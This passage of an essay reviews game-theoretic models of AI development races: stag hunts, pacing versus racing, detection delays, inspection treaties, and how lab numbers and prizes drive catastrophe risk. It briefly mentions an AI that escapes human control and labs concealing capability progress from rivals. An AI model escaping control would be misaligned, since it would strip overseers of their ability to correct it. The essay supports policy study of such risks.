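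A reader of the essay suggested that some of them might not, because superintelligence could mean the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely for the person deciding. Someone who valued winning three times as much as they feared a disaster would build alone unless the risk exceeded 75%. Someone with different preferences would have a different threshold for the same AI.

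The crossover doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, so the author is right that fear of a rival's victory can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But this fear makes cooperation in the stag hunt harder. With a 20% risk and D at 9, a side should pause if it is at least 44% confident that the other will. If losing were as bad as a disaster, it would need to be at least 80% confident.

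Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the main reason to race is also a reason not to race. Americans who want their government to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If they are right, China or Russia might attack American data centres before the project was finished. An AI that could defeat any army would also be extremely dangerous if it escaped control, and even if it didn't, the few people in charge of it could use it to overthrow their own government. Secrecy wouldn't solve the problem, because the leader gains little from its speed if spies can steal the AI, while preventing theft gives the rival more reason to attack.

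In the RAND model, this would mean that A − B and c tend to rise together, a connection that Abraham and colleagues left for later work. A bigger prize therefore doesn't necessarily bring the race closer to a prisoner's dilemma. But Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how much faster the danger would grow than the prize, and they take no position on how likely a loss of control is. A decisive advantage would also make pausing alone worse, so each side would need to trust the other more.

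In Roussel and colleagues' model, states can only race or pause, and the main variable is C, the harm from a disaster relative to the value of winning safely. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of disaster, based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses can still develop superintelligence safely and win, so both states can pause without giving up the chance to win. When the two states are equally capable, luck plays little part, and neither gains anything if the other wins, their formulas make racing the only equilibrium for C below about 1.6 and pausing the only equilibrium for C above about 8.9. Between those values, the game is a stag hunt.

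When one state is ahead, the two states may have different incentives. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both pause. The other state can raise its own chance from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the other state races, each regardless of what the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. In this case, a treaty would mainly have to change the incentives of the state that is behind.

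They argue that governments increasingly see a loss of control as harmful, and they cite opinion polls, the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and the government AI safety institutes that followed. These are signs that governments have noticed the danger, but we can't infer from them whether any government considers a disaster 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, or only half as bad.

### What if the rival will build it anyway?

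Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Tan's players are deciding whether to deploy an AGI or let a rival deploy first. In the simplest case, the AGI is worth V to whoever deploys it, and nothing to the other player. It costs I to deploy and is safe with probability π. If it isn't safe, both players lose D. The two payoffs are:

- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
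- letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a disaster is the same for both options, so it cancels out when a player compares them. The player deploys whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the disaster would be.

If π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 1,000, each player wants to be first to deploy any AGI worth more than 12.5. But the expected loss from a disaster is 200, so deployment is worth the risk only if the AGI is worth more than 262.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. If D doubles to 2,000, the top of the region rises to 512.5 and the bottom stays at 12.5, so the players want to deploy the same AGIs as before, but more of those deployments are not worth the risk.

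Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only if it gained the attacker more than 262.5, and this threshold would rise with the damage from retaliation.

The same cancellation occurs in the other two models. In the RAND example, a country facing an accelerating rival expects 60 − c if it accelerates and 36 − c if it doesn't, so c cancels when the two are compared. In the essay's model, qD cancels when the other side is already building. All three models imply that a player should race if its rival is certain to race, but they differ on whether the rival is certain to. Tan replies to Abraham and colleagues that they describe the decision to start a race, whereas the *Strategic Preemption* model begins with the race under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given.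 But even after a race has started, a player may have reason to think that its rival would stop if the player stopped.

The cancellation also requires that waiting doesn't make the rival's AGI safer. Tan assumes that safety improves with time spent on research, but compares leading and following at the same moment. If one player's waiting led the other to deploy later, when the probability of safety had risen from 0.8 to 0.9, the expected loss from waiting would be 100 instead of 200. Deploying first would then be the better choice only if the AGI were worth more than 137.5. This threshold would depend on the size of the disaster, rising to 262.5 if D were 2,000.

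Beliefs about safety can also have the opposite effect. If a player thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, deploying first appears to reduce the expected loss by 100. Since this exceeds the cost of 10, the player would deploy even an AGI that was worth nothing to it. Tan calls this the saviour premium. It grows with D, so the people who fear a disaster most may have the strongest motive to race. Each side can also believe that it is the safer one.

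Tan considers two remedies that change the payoffs. One is a liability that falls only on the player who deploys, so that it doesn't cancel out. To delay deployment until it benefits the players overall, the liability would have to be 2D, which nobody could pay if D meant global ruin. The other remedy is to share the prize, as the windfall clause would. With the numbers above, the loser would have to receive about 49% of the prize.

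The models also make different predictions about what would follow a limited AI disaster that frightened everyone but left the prize intact. Tan expects the race to continue. In the models by Abraham and colleagues and by the essay's author, such a disaster could raise the players' estimates of c or q enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, though the players would still have to trust each other enough to stop.

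### What the label leaves out

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, dismissed the idea of a treaty on AI safety in a 2024 passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes. He argued that a few months' lead could decide economic and military predominance, and that either side could easily break out of an agreement. His argument specifies some of the race's payoffs, since it implies that A − B is large and that a country that holds back alone has little chance of winning. He doesn't say how large c is in comparison, although he imagines governments that take the danger seriously.

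Aschenbrenner blamed two motives, "the incentive (and the fear that others will act on this incentive)" to race ahead. The incentive alone is enough to cause a race in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas in a stag hunt governments race only because they fear that others will, and reliable inspections could remove that fear.

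## Can labs that watch each other slow down without being forced to?

In most of the models so far, players choose a pace or a level of safety once and can't change it later. Real labs see at least part of what their rivals are doing and can change course. A lab that slows down may lose little if it can speed up as soon as a rival does. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh studied this possibility in two papers in 2026. That year, the heads of several leading labs said they would rather slow down if their rivals did too.

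### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum), and each firm's capability grows at the speed it chooses. A safety threshold, representing the level of capability that safety researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both face the same hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster may occur at a given moment if it has not occurred yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

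Racing means developing at speed 1, and pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability rises, with α larger than β. Firms discount future profits at rate r, and development costs nothing.

Take α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and r = 3, and suppose the hazard is 0.9 whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. Both firms start exactly on it. If they pace forever, their profits grow at g(α − β) = 0.5. For each unit of current profit, the future is then worth

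1/(r − 0.5) = 1/2.5 = 0.40.

If they race forever, their profits grow at α − β = 1, but the hazard reduces the value of the future in the same way as extra discounting:

1/(r − 1 + 0.9) = 1/2.9 = 0.345.

Both firms would rather pace. But this doesn't tell either of them what to do, because neither can choose for the other.

### Slowing down alone and slowing down together

If both firms slow from speed 1 to speed g, the growth rate of their profits falls by (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 in the example. But they avoid a hazard of 0.9, so both are better off slowing down together.

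A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α = 1, because its rival doesn't slow down in return. It avoids at most the same hazard of 0.9, and only while it is ahead, because once the rival takes the lead, the rival's speed keeps both firms in danger. The best reply to a rival that will race whatever happens is therefore to race.

These two costs are the cutoffs that separate the possible outcomes.

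| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

With a hazard of 0.9, the example falls in the middle row, where pacing and racing are both equilibria but racing leaves both firms worse off.

If the danger grows as the leader moves further above the threshold, one number, the effective hazard, is still enough to place the race in the table. It is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the actual, growing hazard. In this example, a hazard that starts at zero and rises by about 6.4 for each unit of distance has an effective hazard of 0.9.

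The table concerns Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's action depends only on the present situation (here, the two capabilities and the threshold). A firm therefore doesn't punish its rival for having raced last year, and responds only if the racing has changed who is ahead. Neither firm could gain by changing its plan in any situation that might arise, even an unexpected one.

In the pacing equilibrium, tied firms on the threshold both move at speed g. If one pulls ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait for it. Suppose the leader is on the threshold with a capability of 0.20 and its rival has 0.10. If the leader paces, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Waiting is worth 0.370 to the leader if the rival then paces too, and 0.340 if the rival keeps racing. Racing is worth 0.345. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects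 the rival to do after catching up.

### When does more danger make a race safer?

Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and with a hazard of 0.9 permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

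Making AI less dangerous at a given distance above the threshold can make a disaster more likely. Suppose a technical fix cuts the hazard from 0.9 to 0.4. Racing is then worth 1/2.4 = 0.417, which is more than the 0.40 from pacing, so the pacing equilibrium disappears. Two firms that could have avoided all risk will race until a disaster happens. The firms prefer this outcome, but the public may not, since its losses don't enter their profits.

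A similar effect occurs in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's race between states, *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always use the most capable version of the technology they can build if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. Above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which neither does. An improvement that lowered the chance from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

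The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* also often has more than one equilibrium. The paper concentrates on the one with the least risk, so its results describe a best case. The best and worst equilibria differ most when the temptation to cut corners is moderate, because each state then holds back only if it expects the other to.

Whether the firms pace also depends on where they start. If they are already above the threshold, they have to pause and live with the hazard until safety catches up. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, two tied firms will do this only if the wait is shorter than about 0.12 units of time. If the wait would be longer, they race forever, even in the pacing equilibrium. The same two firms would have paced forever if they had started on the threshold. Late calls for restraint may therefore fail where earlier ones would have worked, even if the firms' aims and the strength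 of competition haven't changed.

### How long can a lab hide its progress?

So far each firm has seen its rival's capability immediately. In practice, a lab may use a new model internally for months before releasing it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this with a delay, L. New capability does not become visible, bring in profits or create danger until L units of time have passed.

Suppose each firm paces until it sees that its rival has raced, and then races forever. A firm that secretly races gains from its own progress and from the rival's continued restraint. Until the rival can react, the firm's profits grow at α − βg = 1.5. Subtracting this from the discount rate and adding the hazard gives 3 − 1.5 + 0.9 = 2.4. Once the rival races as well, the corresponding figure is 2.9, as before. Secret racing is therefore worth

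(1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9.

With no delay this is 0.345, well below the 0.40 from pacing. It rises with the delay L and reaches 0.40 when L is about 0.61, so pacing can be sustained only if the delay is shorter than that. With a delay of 0.61, the secret racer would build a lead of about 0.3 before its rival reacted. The rival can't exceed speed 1, so it would never close the gap. While both firms survive, the secret racer's profits would be about 36% higher than if its rival had started racing at the same moment.

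A unit of time has no fixed length in the model. If a unit is ten years, the firms discount the future at 30% a year, the hazard is 9% a year, and the longest tolerable delay is about six years. If everything happened ten times as fast, the longest tolerable delay would be about seven months.

The greater the hazard, the slower detection can be before pacing fails. With a hazard of 0.6, pacing fails if the detection delay exceeds 0.09, and with a hazard of 0.8, it fails above 0.35. Once the hazard reaches 1, pacing is an equilibrium however long the delay is, because a firm no longer gains by racing alone. Faster detection can make pacing possible, but it doesn't rule out a race, because racing together is also an equilibrium at every delay.

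Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that in the one-shot models, knowing a rival's capability could raise or lower the risk. Here, prompt information helps because firms can respond to it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could commit to revealing their internal progress, for example by letting an outside organisation that assesses AI models, such as METR, follow their research from the inside.

The assumption that a model creates no danger until the lab deploys it looks doubtful for AI. METR itself published an assessment in 2026 of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. If hidden models are dangerous, a lab that races secretly is exposed to a disaster sooner, which makes cheating less attractive. But a disaster could also happen before the other lab knew that the race had begun.

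### Who dares to pace first?

Both firms prefer pacing, but whether they can be expected to settle on it depends on the delay. Suppose each firm either races from the start or paces until it sees its rival racing. If both pace, each gets 0.400, and if both race, each gets 0.345. The table shows what happens when their plans differ, and how confident a firm must be that its rival will pace before pacing is the better plan.

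| Delay | Racing against a firm that paces | Pacing against a firm that races | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.345 | None |
| 0.1 | 0.360 | 0.316 | 42% |
| 0.3 | 0.382 | 0.284 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.269 | 94% |

With instant detection, a firm risks nothing by trying to pace, because if its rival races, it can start racing at once and do as well as if it had never tried. With a detection delay of 0.5, pacing is still an equilibrium, but a firm with even a small doubt about its rival will race. Labs that distrust each other would therefore need a detection delay well below the limit of 0.61.

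The firms also have to agree on where the threshold is, which everybody can see in the model. If two labs disagreed about how much capability was safe, each could believe that it was pacing and the other was racing, and a response to the supposed cheating could start a real race.

### A pause that gets harder to police

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, measured a related delay in months. Two countries, one six months behind the other, agree to pause work on more capable AI while continuing safety research. If the country that is behind secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. The leader would have those 12 months to find out and restart its own programme.

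In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of inspections, an open race is worth 1, and a secret advance that the other side doesn't answer in time is worth 3.2. A country with a 32% chance of being caught in time expects 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, from cheating, so it has no reason to cheat. Inspections can therefore prevent cheating even though most attempts would succeed.

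Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. The country that is behind could catch up in 8.6 months if it started after one year, and in 5.7 months if it started after two. Inspectors would have less time to catch it, so they must look harder. Enough inspection costs each country about 0.86 at the start, which is less than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. After two years it would cost 1.80, so neither country would pay for it. The agreement can last until month 18.9. Halving the cost of inspections extends this to month 31.8, but if the cost doubles, the countries never sign.

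Gan chose these values for illustration, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the dates, which are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. An agreement can weaken while both sides obey it and the visible gap between them stays the same. It is also harder to sustain between equals, because a secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. Equals can make an agreement work only if a small lead isn't decisive.

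The two approaches give different results when the danger is extreme. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a very high hazard makes pacing easier to sustain because nobody gains by racing alone. Gan also considers a race with an 80% chance of catastrophe, twice the figure in the main example. The leader would then rather keep waiting than respond to a rival's secret advance with an even more dangerous race. The rival knows this, so the threat to restart the race is empty, and inspections deter nobody until about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. The difference depends on whether a country that breaks away alone expects the danger it creates to outweigh what it gains, in which case no threat is needed to deter it.

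### What if a firm that stops cannot start again?

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) removes the option of speeding up again. Both firms advance at the same speed until they stop for good. The danger comes from developing the technology, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point in any equilibrium. At that point, the proportional gain in profit from slightly more capability, with the rival's capability held fixed, no longer exceeds the hazard. A firm whose rival had stopped there would stop too, so each firm can work out that if it stops, the other will follow. Competition may still carry the firms further than a monopolist would go.

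If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing forever can again be an equilibrium. In one example, stopping together is worth 10 for each unit of current profit, and racing forever is worth only 1.18. The hazard is 1, so a disaster arrives after one unit of time on average. Racing forever is an equilibrium if news that a firm has stopped takes more than 15 units to arrive on average. Even at 15 units, when the news has only a one in sixteen chance of reaching the rival before a disaster happens, stopping first is just worthwhile because stopping together is so valuable.

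When news travels faster than this limit, the firms always stop eventually. But each would like the other to stop first, because the firm that continues gains an advantage until it learns that the other has stopped. Both may therefore continue for a while and go somewhat too far. Faster news reduces what a firm can gain by waiting for the other to stop.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. Suppose news takes two units of time on average. If each firm thinks its rival is less than about 9% likely to be rational, both race until a disaster in every equilibrium, even if both are in fact rational. Between about 9% and 17%, stopping at once and never stopping are both equilibria. Above 17%, a firm would stop first rather than face an endless race. If each thinks the other is 50% likely to be rational, the chance that two rational firms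 race forever is at most about 4%.

These thresholds are low only because the firms are patient. If their discount rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5, stopping together is worth only 2, and the thresholds rise to about 26% and 72%. Arguments for racing often claim that a rival will never stop. Here that claim becomes a probability that people can dispute, and in the example with patient firms it justifies an endless race only if the speaker is nearly certain of it.

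Faster news can also do harm when trust is low, because a firm may then be better off waiting to see whether its rival has stopped than stopping at the agreed time. If each firm thinks the other is about 8% likely to be rational, they can stop together when news takes three units of time on average, but not when it takes one. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news takes less than about 0.56 units. A partial improvement in transparency could therefore upset an arrangement that depended on both firms being slow to learn what the other had done.

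A lab that halts a training run can usually start another, so permanent stopping is probably the less realistic assumption for AI. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that their limit on the race no longer holds if firms can resume, because threats to resume could support either a longer race or an earlier stop. The limit also changes if the danger remains after development ends. In that case, only the extra danger from going further would restrain firms, because they face a constant danger, however severe, whether or not they stop.

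### Does the structure of a race decide how it ends?

Between the two cutoffs, the same firms with the same profits, speeds and dangers may race until a disaster or never take any risk. Strong competition alone therefore doesn't make a race inevitable. The effective hazard, as the firms see it, must also be below (1 − g)(α − β), or the firms must detect each other's progress too slowly. Otherwise the outcome also depends on what each firm expects of the other.

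This also limits how far Critch's idea of a robust agent-agnostic process applies. The process here is agent-agnostic, since swapping the two firms changes nothing, but it isn't robust, because between the cutoffs the same firms can reach opposite outcomes.

Labs may restrain each other, but only if they can respond to each other's choices. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research, so it cannot respond to what the others do. One lab's restraint then achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

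Having two equilibria also makes the model harder to test, because between the cutoffs neither racing nor pacing would count against it. A race shows only that the firms are not above the upper cutoff, and pacing shows only that they are not below the lower one. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* does not explain how firms come to expect racing or pacing.

Some results hold whichever equilibrium the firms reach. If safety advances at more than half the maximum speed and the firms discount the future heavily enough, the probability of disaster by any given date has an upper limit, because a firm can pause and rely on its rival's own wish to avoid a disaster. But allowing firms to base their choices on the whole history of the race doesn't always make them safer. If profits grow fast enough relative to discounting and danger, the firms can do better than pacing by cooperating to take turns at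 risky development, at everyone else's expense.

To predict what two particular labs will do, we need evidence about their expectations as well as their payoffs. We could get some by watching how they respond to a new inspection scheme that leaves profits and dangers unchanged. Such a scheme could get them to keep pacing between the cutoffs but not below the lower one, so a race that ended soon after inspectors arrived would be good evidence that mistrust had kept it going.

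## Can "competitive pressure" be divided into parts and measured?

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the outcome of a race often depends on what the firms expect of each other. In 2026, other researchers tried to measure the pressure itself. One group related it to the number of competing firms. The economist Li Gan, whose model of a pause between two countries came up earlier, split it into three parts and gave each a number.

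### When winning is worth less than nothing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh describe the model as the racing-to-the-precipice game with market structure added.

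When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry spends more of the pool on speed, and the AGI that eventually arrives is more dangerous. Above a critical number, firms race even though AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that reaches it.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how such a cutoff can arise. Each firm spends a fraction x of its resources on speed. A firm that spends twice as much on speed as a rival is four times as likely to win. The chance that the winner's AGI causes a disaster equals the winner's x. Safe success is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the others, and a disaster is worth −3 to every firm.

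A firm that moves a little more into speed raises its chance of winning but makes its own success more dangerous. With n firms, the two effects balance at

x = k/(k + 4), where k = 2(n − 1)/n.

The winner's success is then worth (1 − x) − 3x to the winner and −3x to everyone else.

| Firms | Spent on speed (and risk of disaster) | Value of own success | Value of a rival's success |
|---|---|---|---|
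| 2 | 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −0.75 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 | −0.86 |

With five firms, winning is worth −0.14 to a firm and a rival's victory is worth −0.86, so each firm still wants to win. A firm that withdrew while the others carried on as before would expect −0.86, compared with −0.71 if it stayed. Explaining the full model to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda likewise said that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

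Tan's suicide region depends on the same cancellation, but Tan took the probability of a safe AGI as given. Here extra competitors make AGI less safe, so the number of firms affects whether the industry ends up in such a region.

Firms start to regret the race at a different point from the cutoff. With two firms in the example, success is still worth 0.20, but each firm wins only half the time and so expects −0.20 overall. Both would rather that nobody built AGI. We therefore can't tell from a firm's support for regulation which side of the cutoff it is on. Bueno de Mesquita pointed out that such support doesn't prove the firm is public-spirited either, because rules that bind everyone free each firm from having to sacrifice safety to keep up.

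In the example, only the split between speed and safety matters, but in the full model the amount of resources matters too. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. Below the critical number of firms, this also makes AGI less likely to cause a disaster when it arrives, because firms can increase safety as well as speed. Above that number, it makes AGI more likely to cause one.

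Below the cutoff, a faster race is not more dangerous, although accounts of AI races usually describe it that way. A limit on computing power could make a crowded race safer but a race between two firms more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public competitor can sometimes help.

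A regulator would need to know where the cutoff is to use these results. In the simplified version, the cutoff moves from three firms to four if the loss from a disaster is 2 instead of 3, while at a loss of 4, three firms are already past it. Whether a given subsidy for computing power is a good idea could therefore depend on how much the firms fear a disaster.

### The price of one more month

Gan's model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* follows three labs through a takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a constant share of its computing power for capability research, uses 5% for safety research and serves customers with the rest. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. If they survive, each lab's company is worth something, and one lab also wins a prize for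 commercial leadership. The prize is half of the industry's total value.

When the labs use 50% of their computing power for capability research, takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% risk of catastrophe. Halving that share delays the end of takeoff by only about four months, because computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do.

Delay gives safety research more time, and a year of that research reduces the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. But delay also means that the labs run dangerous models for longer. Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of 1.39. The value of a month is the net reduction in H from one more month of delay, so a value of 8% means that H falls by 0.08.

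Suppose one lab considers taking a month longer than its two rivals. It loses 0.25% of its value by waiting, since the labs discount the future at 3% a year. Its chance of winning the prize also falls by about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is worth 1.5 times what the lab expects to have in total, so the lab loses another 2.5%, for a total of 2.75%. Because waiting reduces only the lab's own contribution to the danger, which is a third of the industry's, the month is worth taking only if its value is at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Gan calls this threshold the lab's hurdle.

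A rule that slowed all three labs equally would reduce all of the danger and leave their chances of winning unchanged. The hurdle would then be only 0.25%. For N labs with a monthly discount rate r, the hurdle in a race is

r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π.

The first term is discounting. The second is the hazard externality, the danger that a lab's speed creates for others and that the lab therefore ignores. The third is the contest for the prize, where π is the prize's share of the industry's value and κ measures how much arriving early improves a lab's odds. Gan sets κ at 0.075 a month, so a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The three terms are then 0.25%, 0.50% and 7.5%.

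The table shows what happens when one or both of the last two terms disappear.

| What drives the labs' choice | Hurdle | Research share | Takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (a common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

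### How much of the race is due to the contest?

A common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points, from 75% to 6%. If we remove the contest first, the risk falls to 12%, so the contest appears to account for 91% of the reduction. If we remove the hazard externality first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards lowers it by another 27 points, so the contest appears to account for only 39%.

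The answer changes because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger needs three times as large a reduction in danger to make up for any private loss from delay. The 2.5% loss in the contest therefore adds 7.5% to the required reduction, instead of the 2.5% it would add without the externality.

Gan also averages the two orders, which gives 65%. Game theorists call this average a Shapley value and use it to divide the proceeds of joint work among contributors. It is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't separate two causes whose effects partly depend on each other. Anyone who attributes 91% or 39% of the extra risk to competition for the prize has to state what they assume about the externality.

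The contest's share also depends on how dangerous AI is. When Gan lowers the risk at full speed from 75% to 25% and refits the model, the contest accounts for 69% of the difference if removed first and 20% if removed second. The average is 44%, so by this measure the externality becomes the larger part.

The hurdle rises with the number of labs, from 5.0% with two to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Two labs use 11% of their computing power for research and face a 53% risk. Four labs use 95%, the most they can after setting some aside for safety, and face an 81% risk. This agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but adding a competitor means something different in each model. Their firms divide a fixed pool of resources, while each of Gan's labs brings its own computing power.

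Gan's figures also assume that another lab adds no danger of its own if every lab keeps the same research share. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the contest's part of the hurdle is highest with three labs and lower with four. Individual labs may then race less hard as others join, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five. In the racing-to-the-precipice model, by contrast, extra teams could occasionally make a race safer.

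### Slowing alone, slowing together and publishing everything

If one of the three labs alone adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. A smaller cut by one lab achieves a similar fraction of the reduction possible if all three made it. If one lab goes down to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

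Models of AI races differ on how rivals respond to restraint. According to UChicago Harris, competitors in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model should slow down if one firm credibly commits to do so, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, how rivals respond when a lab slows down slightly depends on the size of the prize relative to the value of the company each lab keeps anyway. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times as much as the company and speed up if it is worth less than that. Gan's main example uses a ratio of exactly three, at which rivals don't respond. The ratio, which Gan assumes without data, therefore determines whether a lab that slows down slightly leads its rivals to do the same.

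Requiring more safety research without limiting speed also helps less than one might hope. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, racing labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. A common rule with the same safety spending would bring it to 4.1%. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

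However, the size of this offsetting effect is doubtful. A lab that spends 75% on research and 25% on safety has nothing left for serving customers. The labs in Gan's model can do this because their payoffs include only what they have after takeoff, not what they earn before it. A real lab that needs its customers' money to pay for computing power could not speed up as much.

The common rule in the table is also close to a complete halt, because the labs use less than a thousandth of their computing power for capability research for almost six years. A single country might not be able to sustain this. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation, estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States stopped. When Gan allows the common rule to delay takeoff by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7% and the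 risk is 47%, which is much lower than 75% but still far above 6%.

The AI Futures Project proposes a rule of this general type. Companies would have to use 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capability research. In Gan's model, a common limit of 5% lowers the risk to 40%, even if safety spending doesn't change.

Labs could also slow to the coordinated pace without any limit on research if they published every capability finding immediately. They would all work from the same frontier, so no lab could get ahead and the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would disappear too. With three labs, each lab's research would move the shared frontier a third as far as if all three had done it, so it would save a third as much time and cause a third as much danger. Because both fall by the same proportion, each lab would weigh time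 against danger just as the whole industry would.

Gan presents this as an ideal that real open-source releases don't reach. A lab that publishes after six months has a six-month head start, and a lab that keeps some of its research private has a reason to race in private. The model doesn't account for published findings also reaching foreign rivals. It also leaves out any danger from people who might use the findings, so the result concerns the labs' incentives rather than the overall merits of open source.

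The AI Futures Project relies on the same incentive for a narrower purpose. It would require labs to publish the results and most of the code from the computing power they set aside for safety. If a lab secretly used this computing power to make its models more capable, it alone would supply the computing power, but its competitors would share the benefit. Auditors would then have less need to decide which experiments count as safety research, which the project thinks would be very difficult for regulators.

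### Is the contest a measurement or a remainder?

Most of Gan's important inputs come from one example in *How to pace the US frontier*. The AI Futures Project described itself as highly uncertain and offered these numbers "for the sake of example": an 18-month takeoff, three companies, a 75% risk at full speed and a risk of about 40% under a system of independent risk assessments. Gan uses the last figure to work out how quickly safety research reduces risk, by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff would have the same effect as the assessments. Gan acknowledges that the 75% risk and the 18-month takeoff are assumptions.

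Gan infers the strength of the contest by assuming that racing labs spend half of their computing power on research. In the example, this implies that a month of delay is worth 8.3%. Discounting and the externality can explain only 0.75%, so Gan attributes the other 7.5% to the contest, the only remaining source in this model.

Anything else that makes labs hurry is therefore attributed to the contest. Suppose the labs' owners are impatient and discount the future at 30% a year instead of 3%. Discounting and the externality then account for 7.5% of the hurdle, and only about 0.75% remains for the contest. The labs behave exactly as before, but the main explanation is now impatience instead of rivalry. An ambitious founder or a company short of money would have a similar effect.

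The assumed danger has an equally large effect. With a 25% risk at full speed, a month of delay is worth only 1.7%, so a much weaker contest is enough to explain the same behaviour. A year's head start then multiplies a lab's odds by about 1.12 instead of 2.5, even though customers and markets are the same in both cases. If the risk is below about 12%, discounting and the externality alone would push labs beyond the 50% share, and no contest is needed to explain their behaviour. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median risks of 5% to 10%, though the risk of a takeoff at full speed should be higher than these general estimates.

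The calculation also fails if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. The same total risk is then spread over a shorter period, so each month spent with dangerous models adds more risk. In a nine-month takeoff with a 50% research share, a month's delay removes 11.0% of cumulative hazard by adding safety knowledge but adds back 6.4% by increasing exposure. A lab whose rivals spent 50% would do better either by almost stopping or by racing at full speed, so no strength of contest makes 50% an equilibrium.

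This failure to fit the assumed research share doesn't mean that short takeoffs are free of racing. If Gan keeps κ at 0.075, labs facing a takeoff of nine or twelve months spend 95% on research. But the median forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the method's main source, put the takeoff period at 9 to 18 months, so the method fails over a good part of that range.

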